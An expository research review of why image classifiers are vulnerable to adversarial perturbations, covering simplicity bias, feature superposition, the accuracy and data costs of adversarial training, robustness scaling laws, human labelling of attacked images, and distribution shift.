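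A network that relies on one feature and ignores the others is easier to attack. To fool a rule that averages $d$ features, an attacker must alter a fixed share of them, so the L2 size of the attack grows as $\sqrt{d}$. With 50 features, it would be about seven times as large as an attack on a single feature. An L∞ limit removes most of this advantage if each feature has its own input value and all are equally easy to reverse, because the attacker can change all 50 at once. Shah and colleagues found that one fixed perturbation could fool their networks on many inputs, and that more than 99% of the perturbation was in the simplest feature. Networks with different designs had nearly the same weakness, which is another possible explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Adversarial training and combining several networks did not make them use the complex features.

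It is unclear how far these results extend to natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments use partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The bias may not be inevitable even on the stacked pictures. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method that treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as the most important features, and reports that networks generally do respond to the photograph.

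One of Shah and colleagues' results poses a problem for the compression theory. They trained networks on data in which a simple feature was made noisy, so that it was right only 95% of the time, while seven-band features were always right. The networks still relied on the noisy feature and scored about 95% on new data. Yet they fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. Each memorized exception lengthens the description, whereas a banded feature takes a fixed number of bits, so with enough data the banded feature must give the shorter description. Either the sample was too small for that, or training missed a shorter description that the network could have learned. Repeating the experiment with much larger samples would help distinguish these two explanations.

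### Changing the bias

If simplicity bias causes fragility, weakening it should make networks more robust. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tried this with CLIP. They count a model as simpler if it responds more to coarse features of an image than to fine detail. In two versions of CLIP they varied the smoothness of the activation function, and in a third, built on a transformer, they rescaled some internal values. They fine-tuned each version on CIFAR-10, attacked it with PGD at an L∞ limit of 0.03, and also tested it on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer collections of similar photographs.

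| Model | Bias | Accuracy under PGD | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | more complex | 41.2% | 90.2% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50 | simpler | 26.6% | 92.3% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-101 | more complex | 33.9% | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| ResNet-101 | simpler | 22.7% | 92.3% | 88.7% |
| Transformer | more complex | 22.6% | 93.9% | 89.3% |
| Transformer | simpler | 17.3% | 94.7% | 89.3% |

More complex models resisted most gradient-based attacks better, as Shah and colleagues' account would suggest, though the ResNet-101 was most robust to PGD at an intermediate setting. Robustness to an attack that uses only the model's output scores showed no consistent trend. Shah and colleagues had also blamed simplicity bias for failures on new kinds of data, but simpler models did slightly better on the new photographs.

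The attack results may also overstate the effect. BIM, an attack nearly identical to PGD, left the more complex ResNet-50 with 88.3% accuracy, so at least one of the attacks was far from finding the most damaging change. Smoother functions give an attack a more useful gradient to follow, so the simpler models may look more fragile partly because PGD works better on them. AutoAttack would be a fairer test.

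In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the bias that best suits each task by using a search procedure to design the function that each neuron applies. When networks sorted standard image sets into classes, the new functions hardly improved on the usual ones. When networks had to output the class number as a quantity for the same images, the new functions clearly helped, and the better networks were also more complex. So the usual bias toward simplicity suits sorting these images into classes, but the images alone do not determine which bias works best.

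Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, defend simplicity more broadly. They trained an image generator on circles with four of the eight combinations of size, colour and background, and it correctly produced the other four. In a reduced version of the task, a network that handled the unseen combinations correctly had smaller weights than networks trained to get them wrong. The comparison favours the correct network, because the others had to fit extra and often arbitrary examples. They also prove that a learner that penalizes complexity finds the right model, but they assume that the right model is the simplest one that fits. In Marty and colleagues' first experiment, which had too few images to justify learning the digits, the simplest rule was wrong.

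### A short rule need not be a fragile one

Description length helps predict which pattern a network learns, but not how large a change would reverse it. Colour was the simplest cue in the digit experiments, yet turning a red digit fully green means changing two of the three colour values by their full range, far more than 8/255. If the two colours had differed by only 4/255, the rule "red means 5 or more" would have been just as short, and an attacker could have swapped the colours without anyone noticing.

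Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer relies on the simple feature even when the classes are much closer together in that feature than in the complex one. They also show that it can do so when the classes are much closer together in the complex feature. The distance between the classes determines the size of the attack, and this distance can be large or small for equally simple features.

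In the Gaussian example, the rules for predicting the label from the coarse value and from the faint value are equally short, since each uses only the sign of one number. The coarse value leaves about 0.6 bits of uncertainty per label and the faint value leaves almost none, so compression favours the faint value, even though a small shift can reverse its sign. Compression can therefore explain why a network would learn a non-robust feature, but the feature is non-robust because of its small scale.

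Description length doesn't account for weights left over from random initialization either. A written rule for handwritten digits doesn't need to mention a corner pixel that is always black. But Marty and colleagues' measure treats the random starting weights as part of the learner and doesn't count them, so a network can keep its untrained response to that pixel without increasing its description length.

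## How storing many sparse features together creates fragility

Description length leaves out how a network stores the features its rules use. Each layer of a network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and there are often more features worth storing than numbers in the list. Llama 3 8B, an open language model, predicts each token from a vocabulary of over 128,000 using a vector of 4,096 numbers. Networks may store more features than a vector has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular, which is called *superposition*. This works only if the data is *sparse*, meaning that each input contains few of the possible features. A photograph of a kitchen, for example, may show a kettle and a sink but few of the other objects a network can recognize.

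If networks do this, the sparsity of natural data helps them predict well and also makes them fragile.

### Why rarely used features can share space

Suppose that feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ in some input and that the layer stores it along a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The layer's vector is then $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer reads feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

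$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is *interference* from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular to each other. In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular.

If a network stores 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, two random feature directions typically overlap by about 0.1. For simplicity, suppose one target feature overlaps by $+0.1$ with 500 of the others and by $-0.1$ with the other 499. When an input contains five of the other features at strength 1, their effects partly cancel, and the network's reading of the target is typically off by about 0.22. Even if all five overlaps are positive, the reading is off by only 0.5. The network can subtract 0.5 from the reading and treat anything below zero as absent. With 500 features present, the typical error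 would be about 2.2, and no threshold could reliably separate a present feature from an absent one.

Now let an attacker raise each of the 500 positively overlapping features by 0.02. The target's reading rises by

$$500 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 1.0$$

so the target seems fully present although it is absent. Each change is 2% of the strength of an ordinary feature, and together they have a length of 0.45, against 2.24 for the five features already there. If the attacker moved the same 500 features up or down at random, the reading would typically shift by about 0.045.

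More generally, if $k$ features are spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, a change of length $\varepsilon$ in the features can shift a reading by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with at most $\varepsilon$ if the features are perpendicular. A real attacker controls pixels and has to find changes that shift many features at once, which may be harder than this calculation implies. But Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that the attacker can exploit interference at every layer, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next.

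### Small networks with adjustable sparsity

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested the link in small artificial networks. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to restore them:

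$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature the network has learned has a column of $W$ with a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared weights, divided by 20, estimates the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, from data with every feature in every input to data with each feature in about a tenth of inputs. They then attacked each network by changing its inputs to make the restored features as wrong as possible, with each change a tenth as long as an average input.

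Sparser data produced more features per dimension and greater vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. A likely reason is that each feature then interferes only with its opposite, and pushes that feature's reading below zero, where it has no effect.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also kept the sparsity fixed and trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks became less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the adversarially trained one.

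This is good evidence that the two are connected, though the measures are ambiguous. Shrinking all of a network's weights would lower its scores for features per dimension and interference, even if the angles between its features stayed the same. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

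### How correlations in the data shape shared weaknesses

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues study how a network arranges its features. In their artificial task, each input contains some amount of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They can therefore recompute the true label exactly after any change to the input, which nobody can do for photographs. The network passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

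For a small L2 change $\delta$ that moves the answer from class $s$ to class $t$, the best attack satisfies

$$\delta_i \;\propto\; v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores input $i$, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which it reads the two classes. If all the classes had perpendicular directions, only evidence for $s$ and $t$ would change. With overlaps, the attack also alters evidence for unrelated classes, in a pattern that looks arbitrary until one knows the overlaps.

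Attacks found by PGD closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual attacks, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A close match is expected with or without superposition, because the network is linear and PGD therefore follows almost the same formula by design.

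In Stevinson and colleagues' controls, 1,000 attempts at each size produced no adversarial examples when the layer had as many dimensions as classes. With a fixed number of dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

They then varied which features tend to occur together, using seven classes in two dimensions:

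| Features in the training data | Attacks that transferred to another network |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 5% |
| Paired, with both members usually present together | 33% |
| Arranged in a ring, with neighbours often present together | 98% |

Networks tend to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other, because that interference would cause errors in training. Correlations in the data therefore limit the possible arrangements. Independent features can settle at almost any angles, so two networks with different random starts end up with different overlaps. The ring fixes the arrangement almost completely, apart from rotation. Rotating every direction together doesn't affect the attack, because the formula depends only on overlaps, which stay the same.

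This explains why attacks transfer between networks, which the leftover-weights account does not. Here the networks also start from different random weights, but the data leads them towards the same overlaps. This explanation also complicates the argument that attacks transfer because networks have learned the same predictive patterns. When the features were independent, every network could learn from the same useful evidence, but attacks still rarely transferred. For attacks to transfer, the networks also had to store that evidence in similar arrangements.

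Gorton and Lewis think overlaps could also explain why networks learned real classes from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images. In their view, the perturbations were combinations of useful features that interfere with the target. This explanation requires the new network to develop similar overlaps.

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to photographs, because seven classes in two dimensions are extremely crowded, and correlations can lead to far more arrangements in a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

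### Indirect evidence from image networks

Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, because nobody can list all the features that a real image network uses. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's values from a much larger set of features while using only a few at a time. More superposition should make the rebuilt values less accurate. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions adversarially trained at L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders rebuilt values more accurately for more robust networks.

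Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, which would leave less for the autoencoder to describe in each layer. Its error would then fall whether or not the remaining features overlapped, so reduced superposition is not the only possible explanation for the drop, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no other.

PGD attacks also increased the number of active autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for attacked ones. In earlier stages, the increase was between 12% and 39%. An attack through many overlapping features should produce this pattern. But an attack that moved the layer's values somewhere unusual for any other reason might also produce it, since the autoencoder would need extra features to describe a vector unlike those it had trained on.

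Stevinson and colleagues came closer to varying superposition directly in a real classifier. They trained *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches together, and added a narrow layer just before the final class scores. Narrowing this layer forces the directions of the classes to overlap. For each successful attack at an L∞ limit of 2/255, they compared two lists of numbers. One recorded how the pixel changes pushed the score of every class, and the other recorded what the overlaps predicted. They left out the original and target classes, for which agreement is automatic. One attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed the score for "ship" up and the score for "horse" down, as predicted. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

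| Dimensions for the ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The overlaps were also similar in networks trained from different random starts, apparently because classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, end up close together.

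However, the rising correlation is partly a result of geometry. The class scores depend on the image only through the narrow layer. If that layer has two dimensions, there are hardly any different directions in which a change can move an image from "truck" towards "car", so the change must affect the other classes roughly as predicted. The correlation describes the form of the attack, not whether more overlap lets a smaller attack succeed. Attacks also succeeded when the ten classes had ten dimensions and barely overlapped. Those attacks must have relied mainly on something else, which could include superposition in earlier layers.

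Stevinson and colleagues also produced the pattern without a narrow layer, by strengthening the penalty on large weights. The number of principal components holding 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that this standard technique may make networks more fragile. Melamed and colleagues' theory suggests that the penalty should make them less fragile, because it shrinks leftover weights. Measuring the smallest successful attack at each strength of the penalty would show which effect is larger.

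Superposition can't be the only cause of fragility, because Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers were fragile and had no hidden layer in which to crowd features together. Stevinson and colleagues accept this and claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause fragility. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause, but their evidence doesn't measure how much of the fragility it causes.

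### Clean neurons and overlapping directions

Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, several studies challenged that evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata (2026) treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "poles". The essay estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job.

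In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the apostle, so it is less of a mixture than the two questions suggest. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

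These results are about neurons, but the superposition account of fragility is about directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) notes that perpendicular features produce mixed neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons, so a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition. Superposition can also occur when every neuron is clean. In a transformer, each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers read. A model can have many more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and their vectors must then overlap even if each neuron responds to only one feature.

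Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe how two components that are never active together on real text can still be strongly connected through the residual stream. Such a connection is harmless on natural data, but an attacker who could activate the right component might use it.

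A similar caution applies to a result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a large language model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, so weak activations evidently matter little on ordinary text. But the attack in the worked example above consisted entirely of weak activations, and it succeeded because they all pushed the same way.

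Cammarata's work on image networks is a more serious challenge. Under the superposition account, a network that runs short of room should pack unrelated features together. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an early image network, across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that the small ones merged related features instead, with one neuron covering many kinds of car. Changing the design, but not the size or the training data, made nearly every neuron in the last layer easy to interpret. If crowded, unrelated features are what make image networks fragile, this version should be much harder to attack than the original, which would be fairly simple to test.

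There is also some doubt about whether features are directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In the simple sum, a stronger push along one direction only gives more of the same feature. The sum might still be a good approximation for the tiny changes that attackers make, but that is an extra assumption. The experiments with artificial networks can't test it because their features are linear by construction.

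## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computation

Besides defending a network, adversarial training tests how well robust patterns in the data predict the label. It penalizes the network for relying on any pattern that a small change to the input can reverse. The accuracy that remains is a lower bound on the accuracy possible with robust patterns, since the network may fail to learn some of them.

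### How adversarial training works

For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem and the outer minimization is the engineer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used settings that are typical for CIFAR-10:

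1. Add a random change within the limit of 8/255 to each image in a batch.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each input value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any total change that exceeds 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, then start again with a new batch.

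Ten steps of the attack are enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The weights change after every batch, so the attack has to start again each time, and each round of training therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The table shows the most robust networks on two public rankings and the best ordinary accuracy on the same images. The CIFAR figures for robust networks come from RobustBench. The ImageNet figures and the last column come from Bunzel.

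| Images | L∞ limit | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same network | Best ordinary accuracy of any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.67% | 75.22% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Bartoldson and colleagues hold the CIFAR-10 record, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed their network first. Bunzel lists the record as 75.28%, but that figure is for a modified version of the network, and a stronger attack has since lowered it to 73.10%. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a network that trained on about a billion web images and beat the previous record by 11.4 points. Its robust accuracy is therefore roughly 71%, well above the figure in the table.

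Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from comparing networks of different designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary networks of the same design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the larger gap there could reflect either finer distinctions between classes or a shortage of examples.

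### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no classifier can avoid the loss of accuracy. In their model, two classes $y = \pm 1$ are equally common, and each input has one strong clue and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

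Suppose the strong clue is right 95% of the time ($p = 0.95$) and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$. The average of the weak clues then has the right sign more than 99% of the time. But with $d = 3{,}072$ weak clues, $2\eta$ is only about 0.11, and an attacker who can shift every value by that much can make the weak clues look exactly like those of the other class.

Any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of $1-\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most

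$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy, whereas one that uses only the strong clue scores 95% on both. This is because the attack makes typical examples of class $+1$ look like natural examples of class $-1$ whose strong clue is wrong. In both, the strong clue points to $+1$ and the weak clues point to $-1$. However much training data it has, a classifier that gets those natural examples right must get the attacked ones wrong.

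The model is also weak as an account of photographs. An attacked input is one that would more often belong to the other class in natural data, so the theorem requires classes that overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes do not overlap.

They call data *r-separated* if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. As in Pal and colleagues' construction, this gap makes a robust classifier possible, and here the classifier can also be perfectly accurate. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member, and it withstands any change smaller than $r$. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in L∞, which would allow robustness up to about 27/255. The smallest separation they found, in a set of house numbers, was 0.094 after they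 removed three duplicate or very noisy images. This is still three times the usual limit on the size of an adversarial change.

These distances are limited evidence that the classes are well separated. The classifier must handle every possible member of each class, and a sample of 50,000 images is too sparse to show how close the classes come to each other. Even with shuffled labels, most images would probably still be far from any image with a different label, because most images in the sample are far from all the others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample does not establish separation in the whole distribution. They also cite studies that found that the minimum error any classifier must make under attack is zero on standard datasets at the usual perturbation limits, but those studies also relied on finite samples.

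### Why robust learning takes more examples

Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training gave 93% robust accuracy on the training images and 44% on the test images. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. It raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% for one training method but did not help standard adversarial training.

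*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had found a similar gap and showed in a simple model why robust learning can need more examples. In the model, two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. If the constant of proportionality is 1, that standard deviation is about 7 at the input dimension of CIFAR-10.

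With a small enough constant, a single labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner simply uses the example's values as weights. Each weight is then mostly noise, but on a new input the noise largely cancels across thousands of values. An attacker can prevent the cancellation by matching each change to the sign of its weight, noise included. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the attack stops working once $n$ is large enough. For an L∞ limit $\varepsilon$ that is small compared with 1 but not vanishingly so, the number of examples needed satisfies

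$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If the dimension increases 16-fold, robust learning needs about four times as many examples, while one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy. The lower bound holds for every learning method, even against an attacker who has only one fixed perturbation per class. Yet a robust classifier exists, since a learner that knew $\theta$ exactly could use it as weights. All that is missing is data.

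How many more examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every input value is either $-1$ or $+1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to $-1$ or $+1$ erases any small change and needs only one example. Adding a similar rounding step to a network made it much easier to train robustly on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but this shortcut isn't available for photographs.

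*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and that the amount of training data matters greatly.

### Why it may take more parameters

A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most its output can change per unit of Euclidean change in the input. If the constant is small, only a large change can reverse a confident answer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions must have a constant of at least roughly

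$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

when the inputs have a typical length of 1. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but the constant is then at least about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Keeping it near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof relies on concentration of measure. A function with a small Lipschitz constant $K$ gives nearly the same output on almost all inputs, so the chance that it matches $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For any of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/K^2$.

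Bubeck and Sellke's result assumes that the data has strong concentration of measure, that no parameter is enormous, and that the labels contain noise that the model partly memorizes. They note that stopping training before the model fits the noise could remove the need for extra parameters to make the model robust.

The estimated number of parameters needed falls sharply when intrinsic dimension replaces input dimension. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, $nd$ is 154 million with 3,072 dimensions but only a million with 20. The WideResNet with zero robust accuracy has tens of millions of parameters, so it is already large enough by the lower estimate. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the input dimension and estimated that $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters are needed, more than any robust network then had. With Pope and colleagues'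 estimate of about 40 dimensions, the same formula gives 560 million, which is within the range of those networks. Bubeck and Sellke proved that intrinsic dimension can replace $d$ on certain curved manifolds, but they call applying this to real images highly speculative.

The law depends heavily on the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption of concentration of measure, and the guarantee for arbitrary bounded data shrinks to about $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor of $d$. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovers the full law for some data with weaker concentration, provided that the model isn't too large relative to the number of examples. Peter also cites a result showing that size alone doesn't ensure robustness, because one simple type of model, which trains only the last layer on top of random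 features, stays fragile however large it gets.

### How robustness grows with scale

Bartoldson and colleagues measured these costs directly. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators that imitate CIFAR-10. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

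where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and $E'$ is the loss that remains however large they get. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that the team had left out of the fit.

With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation is to increase network size $N$ and the amount of training data $D$ at about the same rate. Earlier record holders used networks that were too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about a percentage point with the same amount of training computation. The new record of 73.71% took 500 million training samples. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. If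 the generator of those images learned only from the CIFAR-10 photographs, the photographs must contain more information about robust classification than adversarial training extracts from them directly.

The fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to 90% would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. The largest training runs had used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

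The extrapolation spans nearly nine orders of magnitude, so it could easily be wrong, and the ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. The team also tried a simpler power law with no fixed term $E'$. For one generator, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, below the 0.56 that the main formula treats as the minimum. The data don't yet show which formula is right. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found slow gains, with attack success falling only in proportion to the logarithm of model size. But most of its attacks did not search for the worst case, so it provides little evidence about this ceiling.

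### Whether people still recognize the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer show their original class. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images on which attacks had fooled the record network. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

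The team judged 727 images *invalid*, meaning that fewer than two of the four labellers were right and no person was right with high confidence. For 39% of these images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

The human figure is close to the predicted ceiling, but this may be a coincidence. The sample was only three researchers, and they mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images unaltered, so the attack did not cause all their errors. More importantly, the figure depends on which network the attack targets. Attacks on ordinary networks at this limit rarely change what people see, so people would probably score higher on images from those attacks.

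The invalid images also show that the classes are less well separated to people than the sample makes them look. Changes of at most 8/255 made about 280 test images, nearly 3% of the total, look like another class to most participants, while the nearest real photographs from different classes are much farther apart than that. Some conflict between accuracy and robustness at this limit may therefore be real, but it seems too small to explain why the best network fails on 26% of the images.

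### Existence, data or computation

A typical person in the study correctly labelled about 1,675 of the images that fooled the network, or 17% of the test set, so patterns that identify those images must have survived the attack. This is the best evidence that natural images can be classified much more robustly than networks classify them, and it fits Pal and colleagues' conditions for a robust classifier to exist. It is not quite proof, because the attacks targeted a network. Nobody can compute the change that would most mislead a particular person, so people's true robust accuracy is unknown and could be well below 90%.

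If robust classifiers exist, the large gap in robust accuracy between training and test images suggests a shortage of data. Networks can fit attacked training images almost perfectly, so neither their size nor the optimization prevents them from being robust on those images. Training on synthetic images improves robustness, and people have seen far more than 50,000 images. But the network with the record robust accuracy was also larger than earlier ones and used a better training method, so the improvement can't all be due to data.

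Computation could be a separate obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite an artificial task in which a robust classifier and an accurate one both exist, but the robust one is computationally much harder to find. Nobody has shown that this is true of natural images. The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations applies to WideResNets trained on ten-step attacks, and a different method could need far fewer. Haldar and colleagues' long training without adversarial examples would be a candidate if its robustness held up against stronger attacks.

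## How image classifiers behave on new kinds of images

Images can differ from a network's training data without an attacker altering them, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera trap is set up in another forest. Researchers call this *distribution shift*. If the patterns that attackers exploit also cause errors after a shift, a network's adversarial fragility should help predict those errors.

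### The same objects with different statistics

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suspected that training and test photographs share superficial cues that are enough for a good test score. To check, they changed the cues and kept the objects by splitting each image into wave patterns of different frequencies and removing some of the waves. One filter removed the high frequencies, which left about 37% of the waves in a CIFAR-10 image. The other removed about a tenth of the waves, chosen at random once and used for every image. Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the objects stayed easy to recognize.

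They then trained a 200-layer network on each kind of image and tested it on all of them. The table shows the error rates.

| Training images | Original test images | Low frequencies only | Randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The largest gap between test sets was 28 points for the network trained on randomly filtered images. A 92-layer network had the same gap, so extra depth did not help. On photographs of house numbers, where the low-frequency filter kept only 6% of the waves, the largest gap was about 8 points.

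A network trained only on low frequencies did almost as well on the original images as one trained on the originals, so the low frequencies contain nearly all the information the task needs. The network trained on the originals must still have depended on the high frequencies, because its errors more than quadrupled without them. Some of those errors may instead come from the faint ripples that a sharp frequency cutoff leaves around edges. Training on all three kinds of image nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network anything more abstract about the objects.

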